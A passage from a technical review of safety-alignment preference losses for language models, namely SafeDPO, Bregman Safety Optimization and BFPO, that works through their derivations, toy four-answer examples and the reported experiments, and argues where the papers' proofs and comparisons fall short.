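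The margin also raised DPO-Harmless's helpfulness score from 1.04 to 3.43. This may be because it shifts the emphasis of training from pairs with two safe answers to mixed pairs. Choosing the safer of two safe answers may favour bland replies, whereas in mixed pairs, annotators of the PKU data often found the safe answer more helpful too.

### Deriving a margin from a penalty

The SafeDPO paper introduces the margin as a practical addition and then shows that it does no harm to the optimum. Nguyen and colleagues call it a heuristic and try to derive it from the objective instead. Their framework, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), starts from a reward with a fixed penalty for unsafe answers:

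r_safe(x, y) = r(x, y) − C · h(x, y).

With the usual pull towards the reference model, the best model multiplies each reference probability by e^((r − C·h)/β) and rescales. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes the normalizing sum, as it did in the derivation of DPO. What remains is a product of three factors:

π_safe(y_w | x) / π_safe(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · [P(y_w beats y_l) / P(y_l beats y_w)]^(1/β) · e^(−C(h_w − h_l)/β).

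The first factor is the reference model's preference between the two answers, and the second comes from the annotators' helpfulness judgements. The third is a correction for safety, which equals 1 when the labels match.

In the four-answer example with β = 1, the reference model gives the unsafe y2 and the safe y3 equal probability, so the first factor is 1. Annotators prefer y2 by odds of 2.7 to 1. A penalty of C = 3 multiplies those odds by e^(−3), or about 0.05. The product is 0.14, so the best model under this penalty makes the safe answer about seven times as likely as the unsafe one.

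Nguyen and colleagues then turn the formula into a training loss. They rearrange it so that the annotators' odds stand on one side and everything involving the models on the other:

R_data = P(y_l beats y_w) / P(y_w beats y_l), and R = e^(−(βm + C(h_w − h_l))).

If R equals R_data for every pair, the model being trained maximises the penalised reward. Training should therefore reduce the difference between the two ratios.

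There are many ways to measure the distance between two ratios. BSO uses Bregman divergences, a family in which each member comes from a convex function φ, called the generator. Draw the tangent to φ at R and extend it to R_data. The divergence is the height of the curve above the tangent at that point:

φ(R_data) − φ(R) − φ′(R)(R_data − R).

Since a strictly convex curve touches each of its tangents only once, this distance is zero only when the ratios are equal.

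Nobody can observe R_data directly, because a data set normally records one verdict per pair. Nguyen and colleagues remove it with an exchange argument. Multiplying by R_data turns an average over pairs as the annotators judged them into an average over the same pairs with winner and loser exchanged. Exchanging the two answers turns R into 1/R. The loss for one pair then depends on R alone:

φ′(R) · R − φ(R) − φ′(1/R).

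They prove that, with enough model capacity, every generator in the family leads to the same best model. For one choice of φ, the logistic generator, the loss simplifies to log(1 + R), which is

−log σ(βm + C(h_w − h_l)).

This has the same form as the SafeDPO loss, with C in place of Δ. Nguyen and colleagues say that it is exactly the SafeDPO objective and that the margin follows from the penalised reward.

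### Whether BSO recovers SafeDPO

The two formulas match, but they apply to different data. Nguyen and colleagues derive theirs for pairs in the order annotators gave them. SafeDPO applies its loss to sorted pairs, in which the preferred answer is never unsafe.

When the preferred answer in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, h_w = 1 and h_l = 0 before sorting, so the derived loss is −log σ(βm + C). With C = 10, the penalty leaves this pair with almost no effect on training, as the margin did in DPO-Helpful. The small push that remains is still towards the unsafe answer because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the penalty changes the strength of a push but not its direction. In SafeDPO, by contrast, the same pair is swapped and pushes towards the safe answer with a weight of nearly 1.

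In theory, the derived loss doesn't need a swap to reach the right model. Annotators prefer y2 to y3 in about 73% of comparisons and y3, the safe answer, in the other 27%. With C = 10, the 73% have almost no effect at first, while the 27% push the model strongly towards y3 and account for all of the reversal in order. As y3 gains probability, this push weakens and the opposing push recovers. With β = 1, the two balance when y3 is about 8,100 times as likely as y2, which is the ratio the penalised reward requires.

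If the data set contains only one verdict, and that verdict favored y2, nothing in the data can do this. The loss then has almost the same effect as filtering, which deletes the pair.

Kim and colleagues had in effect already tested the logistic member of BSO with C = 10. Their DPO-Helpful model with a margin of 10 was trained with the same loss on the same unswapped helpfulness preferences. The derived loss without sorting is a different method from SafeDPO, and with this data its harmless ratio was about 46 points lower than SafeDPO's.

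Once Nguyen and colleagues sort the pairs, the logistic member of BSO with C = Δ is identical to SafeDPO. But the sorting comes from their separate argument about very large penalties, not from the ratio-matching loss.

Sorting also changes the meaning of C. In the penalised reward, C determines how much probability the best model gives unsafe answers. With sorted data, that probability is zero whatever the value of C, because the safe answer always wins. The proof that BSO finds the best model for the penalised reward assumes that either answer can win any pair, and sorting violates that assumption. In the logistic version, C then serves only to aid training and, like Δ, does not change the optimum. The criticism that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic applies equally to the version of BSO that people would actually train.

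### Giving mixed pairs more weight

The more original part of BSO is the choice of generator. Different generators give a pair different weights as training goes on. Writing W(R) for the weight, Nguyen and colleagues show that

W(R) = R² · φ″(R) + φ″(1/R) / R,

where φ″ is the second derivative of the generator. After sorting, a pair with two safe answers starts at R = 1. A mixed pair starts at R = e^C, and its R falls towards zero as the gap grows.

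Nguyen and colleagues want pairs with matching labels to keep about the weight they have in DPO, and mixed pairs to weigh much more. The logistic generator meets only the first aim, because its weight can't exceed 1. They prefer the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), a generator from earlier work on preference losses. Its extra setting, λ, controls how fast the weight grows. The table compares SBA with the logistic generator and with KLIEP and LSIF, two generators named after older methods of estimating probability ratios.

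| Generator | Weight W(R) | At R = 1 | When R is very large | When R is near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | R / (1 + R) | 0.5 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| KLIEP | R + 1 | 2 | grows like R | approaches 1 |
| LSIF | 2R² + 2/R | 4 | grows like 2R² | grows like 2/R |
| SBA | (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4 | 0.5 | grows like R^(1+λ)/4 | grows like R^(−λ)/4 |

The paper's analysis covers R = 1 and very large R. The last column follows from the same formulas and matters for sorted data. Once the model strongly favours the safe answer of a mixed pair, the logistic weight approaches zero and the pair has almost no further effect on training. Under SBA with λ = 0.2, the value Nguyen and colleagues chose, the weight never falls below about 0.38 and eventually rises again, so the pair keeps pushing the model away from the unsafe answer. When annotators disagree, their opposing verdicts limit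 this push. Sorting removes those opposing verdicts in mixed pairs, so the push continues for as long as training lasts.

Nguyen and colleagues' main setting is C = 30, so a mixed pair starts at R = e^30 and the SBA formula gives it a weight of about 10^15, compared with 0.5 for a pair with two safe answers. A penalty of 30 isn't moderate with this generator, even though they sort the data so that a "moderate" C will keep the gradients stable.

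As a safeguard, the training set-up caps the overall size of each update's gradient at 10. When the gradient exceeds the cap, the contributions of all the pairs in the batch shrink together. If the code follows the published formula, one mixed pair early in training would therefore leave the pairs with two safe answers in its batch, and the helpfulness judgements they carry, with almost no effect on the update. This is hard to reconcile with the good helpfulness results in the paper, so the code may scale the penalty differently from the formula.

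BSO also takes more tuning than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. They say it adds only one setting to DPO, but the version they recommend has both C and λ.

### BSO's experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested BSO on two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They used public versions already tuned to follow instructions, and trained them on the same data as Kim and colleagues. Each run made three passes over the data and took about 20 minutes for Qwen and 45 for Llama on a single H200 graphics processor.

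The experiments compared BSO with four alternatives: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO, and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and safety afterwards. Every model gave one response to each test prompt. One network scored the responses for helpfulness, and another classified them as harmful or not.

Nguyen and colleagues report that BSO was the only method to improve both helpfulness and safety on both models, while Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO improved safety but lost some helpfulness. BSO's advantage was smaller on Llama than on Qwen, which they attribute to Llama being a stronger starting model. They also had DeepSeek-V4, a language model, judge the Llama responses, and it too rated BSO highest for both helpfulness and safety. SafeDPO was fairly close in safety but less helpful. The paper presents all of these results in charts without a table of scores,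 so the size of the advantage is hard to determine.

Two further experiments on Qwen varied the settings one at a time.

| Setting | Values tested | Best value | Effect of lower values | Effect of higher values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty C (with λ = 0.2) | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45, 50 | 30 | helpfulness stays high, safety barely improves | from 40 up, safety drops and helpfulness suffers |
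| SBA setting λ (with C = 30) | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.2 | weaker balance of the two | gradual decline at 0.3 and 0.5, collapse of both at 0.6 and 1.0 |

At C = 30, BSO was slightly safer than SafeDPO.

Results are poor at low C, even though the SBA formula with C = 5 already gives a mixed pair a starting weight of about 100, some 200 times that of a pair with two safe answers. The cap on the gradient probably cancels most of this extra strength. A larger C more likely helps by keeping mixed pairs dominant for longer, since their weight falls to 0.5 only when βm reaches C. SafeDPO's margin seems to work the same way.

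The drop in safety from C = 40 upwards must come from the training process rather than the training objective, because in sorted data a larger C never makes an unsafe answer more attractive. Kim and colleagues also found that a margin of 50 was harmful, but it reduced helpfulness rather than safety, and they used a different loss.

The comparison with SafeDPO is weaker evidence than it appears from the charts. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of C and six of λ and picked the best combination using the same kind of evaluation as in the main results. They don't report a similar search for SafeDPO, or the margin they used for it. They also don't report runs with different random seeds, which matters because the safety lead on Qwen is slight.

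The experiments also don't show that the new weighting is responsible for the improvement. If SafeDPO ran with its usual margin of 10, BSO differed from it in both the generator and the size of the margin. Training the same two models with the logistic loss and C = 30 would separate the two effects and take about an hour of computing.

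## Giving each pair a numerical target

In SafeDPO, training on a mixed pair always pushes the gap m wider, however wide it already is. Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) instead gives every pair a target value for m, calculated from the two safety labels. Zhang and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) and Oxford released BFPO in August 2024, about nine months before the SafeDPO preprint, and ICLR accepted it for 2025.

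### The four targets

With unsafe answers coded as h = 1, the loss for one pair is

L = (m − t/τ)², where t = 1 − α − 1.5·h_w + 0.5·h_l.

The winner is always the response preferred for helpfulness, so BFPO doesn't reorder the data. τ plays the same role as β in DPO, and the constant α shifts all the targets together. Zhang and colleagues use α = 0.5 in their main experiments, which gives t = 0.5 − 1.5·h_w + 0.5·h_l. The two labels produce four possible values of t.

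| Helpfulness winner | Loser | t | Target for m at τ = 0.01 | Answer that the pair favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | 1 | 100 | the safe one |
| safe | safe | 0.5 | 50 | the more helpful one |
| unsafe | unsafe | −0.5 | −50 | the less helpful one |
| unsafe | safe | −1 | −100 | the safe one |

A negative target has the same effect as swapping the pair. In a mixed pair, the safe answer should lead by 1/τ regardless of which answer the annotators found more helpful, so the helpfulness judgement has no influence on these pairs, just as in SafeDPO.

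For two safe answers, the target of 0.5/τ equals the target that IPO, the earlier squared loss, uses for every pair when κ = τ. At α = 0.5, BFPO is therefore IPO on reordered pairs, with the target doubled for mixed pairs.

BFPO also starts out very close to SafeDPO. At m = 0 the slope of a squared loss is proportional to its target, so the push on a mixed pair is twice as strong as on a pair of safe answers. SafeDPO with its usual margin of 10 starts with the same two-to-one ratio. The methods diverge as the gap grows. With τ = 0.01, BFPO's push on a mixed pair has halved by the time the gap reaches 50, falls to zero at 100, and reverses beyond that, while SafeDPO's is still at half strength at a gap of 100.

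The methods differ mainly in how they treat pairs with two unsafe answers. The ICLR version of SafeDPO drops these pairs, and so do Nguyen and colleagues. BFPO trains the model towards the less helpful answer. Zhang and colleagues rank helpful, safe answers first and unhelpful, safe answers second. They are "neutral" towards harmful, useless answers and rank harmful, thorough answers last.

A reasonable argument for this is that detailed instructions for a crime usually do more damage than vague ones. It also keeps prompts in the training set that SafeDPO may lose altogether. But training on such a pair still raises the probability of one harmful answer relative to another. It also rewards answers for being less accurate, less informative or less obedient, which is how annotators of the PKU data define unhelpfulness. A model could learn from these pairs to give poor harmful answers instead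 of declining.

### Solving the four-answer example

In the four-answer example, where y1 and y3 are the safe answers, no model can meet all six targets at τ = 1. Answer y1 should lead y3 by 0.5 and y3 should lead y2 by 1, so y1 would lead y2 by 1.5, but the target for that pair is 1.

Minimizing the squared loss resolves such conflicts by compromise. If every pair is equally common and the reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/4, each answer's best-fit score is the sum of its targets divided by four. For y1 this is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.625. The resulting probabilities are proportional to e^(score/τ).

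| Answer | Sum of targets in its favour | Score | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 (safe) | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.41 | almost 1 |
| y2 (unsafe) | −2.5 | −0.625 | 0.12 | about 10^(−54) |
| y3 (safe) | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.32 | about 10^(−11) |
| y4 (unsafe) | −1.5 | −0.375 | 0.15 | about 10^(−43) |

The order is y1, y3, y4, y2, as intended. Zhang and colleagues got the same order when they trained a four-answer model for 1,800 steps at τ = 1, with five repeats. IPO on the helpfulness winners ranked the unsafe y2 second, as DPO did.

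But at τ = 1, unsafe answers still have 27% of the probability, which happens to equal their total under the helpfulness-only model with the rewards assumed earlier. In this example, BFPO changes which unsafe answer is more likely and leaves both less likely than y3, but it doesn't reduce the overall chance of an unsafe answer.

The language-model experiments use τ = 0.01, which multiplies every gap by 100. Unsafe answers then have almost no probability. The safe answer y3 also has almost none, because its log probability is 25 lower than y1's. The exact solution is therefore close to a model that always gives its best answer.

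In practice, training may stop well short of these gaps, but the choice of τ still matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues report that 95.24% of their model's answers to harmful prompts were harmless at τ = 0.01, against 81.45% at τ = 0.1 and 77.52% at τ = 1. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general requests, was 13.33 at τ = 0.01 and between 6 and 7 at the higher values. At τ = 1 the largest target is a gap of 1, which is tiny for an answer of a hundred or more tokens, so 77.52% is probably close to the model's rate before preference training. Zhang and colleagues say that τ affects convergence more than it affects the balance between safety and helpfulness, and that the learning rate and training length would need retuning for each value. They didn't retune them, so the higher values may look worse than they should.

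### The reward behind the targets

The targets come from a reward that multiplies safety by helpfulness:

g(y) = (s(y) + A) · (p(y) + 1/2).

Here s(y) is the probability that people judge answer y safe, so it is 1 for a clearly safe answer and 0 for a clearly unsafe one. The second factor contains p(y), the chance that annotators find y more helpful than another answer drawn at random from the model. A is a constant that equals S in the paper's main text, where S is the average safety of the model's answers to that prompt.

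Zhang and colleagues multiply the safety and helpfulness rewards because some earlier reinforcement-learning systems count helpfulness only once the safety reward passes a threshold. They argue that the product approximates this rule when both rewards are on the same scale.

The best model under g has a log-ratio gap of (g(y) − g(y′))/τ between any two answers y and y′, by the same formula as in DPO. A squared loss with this gap as its target would recover that model, but nobody can compute the target because s and p are averages over a large group of annotators.

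The second step replaces the unknown difference with t, which needs only one helpfulness verdict and two safety labels. A single t is a crude estimate of g(y) − g(y′), but t in favour of y averages g(y) minus a constant over all the answers that y might face. This gives the paper's equivalence theorem, that the squared loss has the same solution with the crude targets as with the exact ones, much as random errors in the data do not bias a regression line.

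The theorem assumes that both answers in a pair are independent draws from the model in training, but in practice BFPO trains on a fixed set of answers that other systems wrote. The assumption also creates a problem in the proof, which compares only the terms that contain the model's log probabilities and discards the rest. If the pairs come from the model, the discarded terms also change as it learns.

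Drawing the pairs from a fixed source removes this problem and makes the algebra valid. But S and p then become averages over the answers in the data, so the reward depends on which answers the data set contains. Each answer would also have to be paired with many others, while a preference data set may have only one or two pairs per prompt.

The proof also assumes that whether y beats another answer is unrelated to whether the other answer is safe, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. This is least likely to hold for harmful requests. The four-answer example avoids the problem because its safe and unsafe answers alternate when ranked by helpfulness. If the two unsafe answers are the most helpful, the fitted model puts the better safe answer 0.25 ahead of the other safe answer, while the reward implies a gap of 0.125. The order is still as intended, so violating the assumption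 seems to distort the size of the gaps more than their direction, at least at α = 0.5.

### Checking the intended ranking

The reward as printed in the main text doesn't always rank safe answers above unsafe ones. With A = S, an unsafe answer that annotators always prefer (p = 1) scores 1.5·S, while a safe answer that they never prefer (p = 0) scores 0.5·(1 + S). The unsafe answer scores higher whenever S is above 0.5. At S = 0.9, it scores 1.35 and the safe answer scores 0.95.

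So the ranking fails on prompts that the model already answers safely most of the time, and it would fail on more prompts as training made the model safer.

The printed reward corresponds to α = 0, and the loss has the same flaw at that setting. The four targets are then 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, in the order of the first table. Suppose a prompt has five answers, and only the most helpful is unsafe. The unsafe answer gets −0.5 from each of its four pairs, for a score of −0.4. The least helpful safe answer gets 0.5 from its pair with the unsafe answer and −1 from its pair with each of the other three safe answers, for a score of −0.5. At τ = 0.01, the best fit makes the ratio of the unsafe answer's probability to that safe answer's probability about 22,000 times what it is under the reference model.

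Zhang and colleagues don't train with α = 0 in their main runs, and the shift to 0.5 repairs the ranking. Their appendix B.4 works out which reward goes with which targets. One of its equations has a misprinted subscript, but the line above it gives the correct relation, A = S − 2α. At α = 0.5 the reward becomes

g(y) = (s(y) + S − 1) · (p(y) + 1/2).

The first factor is S for a safe answer and S − 1 for an unsafe one. For any S between 0 and 1, S is positive and S − 1 is negative, so more helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer and lowers it for an unsafe one. Every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one.

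Appendix B.5 and the proposition it supports derive α differently, but their reward formula is wrong. The proposition allows separate shifts of the winner's and the loser's safety labels, and puts one shift into each factor of the reward. Moving both labels down by one half gives the targets for α = 0.5, but the proposition pairs them with the reward (s + S − 1/2)·p. Under this reward, a very helpful unsafe answer again outscores a useless safe one when S exceeds one half. In the four-answer example, this reward would put y1 ahead of y3 by 0.5, but fitting the actual targets gives a lead of 0.25, as B.4 predicts.

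The shift does work if the average S moves with the labels. It then amounts to coding a safe answer as +1/2 and an unsafe one as −1/2. Setting α = 0.5 restores the order because helpfulness now multiplies a negative number when the answer is unsafe.

### The Mistral experiment

Zhang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-v0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations, including some safety data. The preference stage used 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions with helpfulness rankings, and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. UltraFeedback has no safety labels, so they treated all of its answers as safe. They trained only one part of each layer. The preference stage took about six hours on four A100 graphics processors.

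To test generated answers, they prompted the model with four collections of harmful or toxic requests and used a classifier from the HarmBench project to judge whether each answer was harmless. The DPO and IPO baselines trained on a simple mixture of the same two data sets, with the safer answer as the winner in PKU pairs and the more helpful answer as the winner in UltraFeedback pairs. Each BFPO update instead combined a batch from the safety data with an equal batch from the helpfulness data.

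| Training run | Balanced sampling | AlpacaEval | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO | no | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| BFPO, α = 0 | no | 15.59 | 88.76% |
| BFPO, α = 0 | yes | 12.76 | 92.87% |
| BFPO, α = 0.5 | yes | 13.33 | 95.24% |

Results vary more widely than the averages show. On AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, 4.23% of the DPO model's answers were harmless, compared with 88.65% for IPO and 98.65% for BFPO. Training with DPO on the safety data alone produced 96.91% harmless answers across the four collections, slightly more than BFPO, but an AlpacaEval score of only 4.34.

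The paper also measures safety by accuracy on questions about bias, ethics and toxicity, where all the runs in the table scored between 58% and 61%. BFPO seems to have changed what the model writes far more than its ability to recognise harm.

### Labels, squared loss or sampling

BFPO scores 55.5 points higher than DPO, but IPO already scores 50 points higher than DPO. The DPO and IPO runs used the same data and the same winner in each pair, and differed only in the loss. Most of BFPO's gain over DPO therefore doesn't come from the numerical safety targets.

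It is less clear why the squared loss helped so much. Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's poor result to the mixture of data, which they say biases training towards helpfulness, but the same mixture didn't do this to IPO. This may be because IPO stops widening the gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair once it reaches its target, while DPO keeps widening it at the expense of safety. They didn't test this, and the DPO run is so unsafe that it is a poor baseline for comparison.

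Replacing IPO's single target with label-dependent ones, without balanced sampling and with α = 0, lowered the share of harmless answers by 1 point and raised AlpacaEval by 2.4. The IPO baseline already had the safer answer as the winner of each PKU pair, so the labels could add little about which answer to avoid. The results fit this, since the labels also let BFPO learn which of two safe answers was more helpful.

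Balanced sampling then added 4.1 points of safety, and the shift to α = 0.5 added another 2.4. The gain from balancing is surprising because the two data sets were the same size, so random draws from the mixture would already give equal amounts of each on average. Balancing only keeps the proportions equal from one update to the next, although the published algorithm may also double the number of examples used in each update, since it adds the gradients from two batches.

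The small differences between the steps after IPO in the table may be due to chance. In a separate series of runs with balanced sampling, the share of harmless answers fell from 92.87% at α = 0 to 87.39% at α = 0.1, and was 91.73% at α = 0.3. The drop of 5.5 points between neighbouring settings is larger than any of the steps after IPO, and the targets don't explain it, since raising α strengthens the push against unsafe winners. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs.

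At α = 0.9, 96.66% of answers were harmless, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 7.21. The target for two safe answers is 1 − α, which is only 0.1 at this setting. Every UltraFeedback pair counts as a pair of safe answers, so the model learns very little from any of them.

Doubling the target for mixed pairs doesn't seem to matter much either. Zhang and colleagues varied that target from 0.75 to 2.5 while keeping the targets for matching labels at 0.5 and −0.5. The share of harmless answers stayed between 94% and 96%, and the largest target reduced the AlpacaEval score to 9.00. When they trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, IPO reached 93.97% and BFPO 94.73%.

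IPO with balanced sampling and BFPO at α = 0.5 without balanced sampling are the two missing runs that would settle most of this. On the present evidence, labels made little difference to the safety of generated answers once IPO had safety comparisons to train on. BFPO still has a practical advantage because it doesn't need those comparisons.

### Training on 1,500 red-teaming prompts

A smaller experiment gives better evidence for the labels. Zhang and colleagues started with Zephyr-7b-beta, a public chat model already trained from Mistral with DPO on helpfulness data. They had it write two answers to each of 9,000 harmful prompts, labeled the answers with the HarmBench classifier, and kept about 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers. Another model, PairRM, ranked the answers for helpfulness, so no human annotators were needed. Training took around ten minutes.

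The share of harmless answers rose from 62.94% to 88.79% with BFPO, compared with 74.39% for DPO and 72.82% for IPO. The AlpacaEval score also rose, from 10.99 to 14.41. There was no separate helpfulness data to balance, so sampling can't explain BFPO's lead of 14 to 16 points. The squared loss can't explain it either, because IPO also uses one and did no better than DPO.

Pairs with two unsafe answers may explain part of BFPO's lead. Zhang and colleagues selected prompts that Zephyr had answered harmfully, so such pairs were probably common. Their labels don't show which of two unsafe answers is safer, and the paper doesn't specify how they picked the winner for the baselines. If they used the more helpful answer, DPO and IPO trained the model to prefer the more helpful of two harmful answers, while BFPO trained it to prefer the less helpful one. Dropping those pairs for all three methods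 would show how much of the lead depends on them.

Another reason for caution is that the same classifier labelled the training answers and judged the test answers, so a model could score higher by learning the classifier's errors. This affects all three methods, but BFPO could benefit most because it uses the labels most directly.

### Later criticism and an outside test

Several later papers object to fixing the balance between safety and helpfulness before training. In *MidPO*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that learn from fixed data with a constant safety margin adapt poorly and produce models that still give harmful answers to unsafe requests. Their evidence comes from MODPO, which uses a trained safety reward, and they didn't test BFPO. The criticism about adaptation also applies to BFPO, which gives every mixed pair the same target however serious the harm. MidPO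 trains one expert for safety and another for helpfulness, and a small network sets how much each contributes. *PEO* (2025), which takes up the term "bi-factorial", also trains separate helpful and harmless models, then combines them.

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue that BFPO's predefined ranking can introduce unwanted bias and may not suit other settings, and that changing the balance requires retraining. They are right about retraining, because α is part of the loss. Their alternative adds together weight changes from separately trained models, so a user can adjust the balance after training.

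They also tested BFPO on two Llama models and on Mistral-7B, and got much worse results than Zhang and colleagues had reported. GPT-4o gave it the lowest harmlessness score of five methods on all three models. Its average score from a harm-scoring network was on the unsafe side of zero. Human raters ranked its answers above those of competing methods 34% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. However, BFPO refused only 6.5% of harmless questions, the lowest rate of the five methods.

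However, Liang and colleagues tested a rewritten version of BFPO, not the published loss. To compare it with their own DPO-based method, they turned it into a DPO loss in which β becomes τ/(2t). At α = 0.5, a mixed pair with a safe winner has t = 1 and so a β of τ/2, while a pair of safe answers has t = 0.5 and a β of τ. The initial push of a DPO loss is proportional to β, so mixed pairs start with half the push of safe pairs, whereas in the original loss they start with twice as much.

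A smaller β also makes the push last longer, so enough training might restore the emphasis on safety, but Liang and colleagues made only two passes over the data. Unlike the Mistral model of Zhang and colleagues, their models also had no safety examples in the earlier fine-tuning stage. The low harmlessness scores could come from the rewritten loss, the different starting point or a weakness in BFPO. Running the original squared loss on the same three models would help to distinguish between these explanations.

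## What constraint these losses impose

BFPO's fixed targets lead to an ideal model that gives unsafe answers a little probability, while SafeDPO's ever-widening gaps lead to one that gives them none. Kim and colleagues claim that SafeDPO solves the strictest version of the problem, the hard constraint. That is true of an ideal model under four premises, which real data and training only partly meet.

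### Four requirements on the same answers

The table compares the requirements on the four-answer example by showing the best model under each. The set-up is the same as before, with β = 1, except that y2 is slightly more helpful, so the rewards are 3, 2.5, 1 and 0.

| Requirement | y1 (safe) | y2 (unsafe) | y3 (safe) | y4 (unsafe) | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.339 | 0.076 | 0.028 | 37% |
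| At most 10% unsafe answers | 0.793 | 0.092 | 0.107 | 0.008 | 10% |
| Penalty of 5 on each unsafe answer | 0.877 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |
| Hard constraint | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 | 0% |

A penalty C multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by e^(−C/β). Without a penalty those odds are 0.58 to 1. A penalty of 5 multiplies them by 0.0067, which leaves about 0.4% of the probability on unsafe answers.

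The best model under the 10% limit is also the best model under a penalty of about 1.65. That penalty lowers the odds of an unsafe output from 0.58 to 0.11, which makes the unsafe share 10%.

This holds in general. The standard way to maximise an objective under a limit is to subtract a multiple λ of the amount by which the model exceeds the limit. Here that amount is E[h] − 0.1, where E[h] is the share of unsafe answers. The 0.1λ term doesn't depend on the model, so the reward becomes r − λh, where λ is the penalty for each unsafe answer. If the model meets the limit without a penalty, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ takes the value at which the unsafe share is exactly 10%.

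An average-cost limit works the same way, except that the penalty is λ times the harm score, so worse answers lose more reward.

### Finding the penalty or fixing it

With four answers, we can find the right penalty, λ, with a line of algebra. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so methods that limit the average cost search for λ during training. They raise it when the average cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below.

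Safe RLHF does this with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduced C-DPO as an alternative that takes less compute and uses preference pairs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, C-DPO subtracts λ times the harm score from each answer's reward and relabels the pairs by the result. It therefore still needs a reward model and a cost model.

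Training with the label-based losses involves no search for a penalty. SafeDPO's penalty is infinite. In BSO, the developer chooses the penalty C before training, but sorting the pairs in effect makes it infinite too. BFPO is closer to a finite penalty because its product reward is bounded and leaves every answer some probability.

A developer who chooses a penalty beforehand can't tell from it how many unsafe answers will remain. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of a method by Huang and colleagues (2024), which adds λ times a safety score to the reward. The harmless ratio was 88% for PeCAN at λ = 1.0 and 45% for MoCAN at λ = 0.9. MoCAN's scores come from trained reward and cost models and PeCAN's come from language models, so the same λ probably doesn't mean the same thing in both.

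A limit does set the rate of unsafe answers, but only on average over all prompts. Suppose a model sees two prompts equally often. The first has the four answers above. The second is identical except that the unsafe y2 has a reward of 5.5. A penalty of 3.84 brings the average unsafe share to 10%, with about 1% on the first prompt and 19% on the second. The model therefore gives unsafe answers most often where they are most helpful, and detailed help with a harmful request is often the most dangerous kind of unsafe answer.

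### How large a penalty must be

In Proposition 4.2 of the SafeDPO paper, Kim and colleagues prove that the best model under the finite-penalty reward r − C·h approaches the best model under the hard constraint, or infinite penalty, as C grows. They assume that all rewards lie between r_min and r_max and that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe answers a total probability of at least δ > 0.

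The proof works from the worst case, in which every unsafe answer has the highest reward, every safe answer has the lowest, and the safe answers have a total reference probability of only δ. The odds of an unsafe answer are then

((1 − δ)/δ) · e^((r_max − r_min − C)/β).

To keep the total unsafe probability at or below ε, these odds must be no higher than ε/(1 − ε). Solving for C gives

C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε).

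If the rewards span 10 points, β = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10 + 0.22 + 0.46, or about 10.7. A penalty of that size guarantees that at most 1% of the best model's answers to any prompt are unsafe. Reducing ε to one in a million raises the bound only to 11.6, because the logarithms are multiplied by β.

The bound is cautious. In the four-answer example it requires a penalty of 5.2 to guarantee a 10% share, although 1.65 is enough.

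The penalty doesn't change the proportions among the safe answers. The penalised model and the hard-constrained model therefore differ only in their share of unsafe answers, and this difference disappears as ε goes to zero.

SafeDPO's usual margin of 10 is close to 10.7 only by coincidence, since the margin doesn't change the best model.

### A safe answer to every prompt

Proposition 4.2 is about the best model under an objective, while SafeDPO trains on a finite set of labelled pairs. Applying the proposition to SafeDPO's training requires several premises. The first is that a safe answer exists, and Kim and colleagues say a refusal can always provide one.

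They are right about what the proposition covers. A language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, and the bound shows that this is enough. With β = 0.1, lowering δ from 0.1 to 10^(−20) raises the required penalty by only 4.4.

In training, though, a refusal helps only if it appears in a pair, and the sorting rule doesn't add refusals to the pairs. A refusal also may not always be safe. If a user asks how to help a friend who has taken an overdose, declining to answer could do harm. If annotators labelled every possible answer to that prompt unsafe, including the refusal, no model could satisfy the hard constraint. A model could still meet an average limit by giving safer answers to other prompts.

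### Correct labels

Automated tools often label the PKU data differently, as did the people who worked on it. Ji and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, matched 88% of the safe/unsafe labels and its predecessor 78%. OpenAI's Moderation API matched 53% and caught only 5% of the unsafe answers. Even a classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on their own data matched only 93% of the labels.

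The choice of judge can matter more than these figures suggest. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used two safety classifiers to judge the answers Llama-3-8B gave to PKU test prompts before any safety training. One classified 68% of the answers as unsafe and the other 25%. A model trained to give no unsafe answers by one classifier's standard may give many by another's.

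Random labeling errors make SafeDPO's infinite penalty finite. Suppose each label has an independent 12% chance of being wrong, and the dataset contains many copies of the y2–y3 pair. With rewards of 2.5 for y2 and 1 for y3, annotators find the unsafe y2 more helpful 82% of the time.

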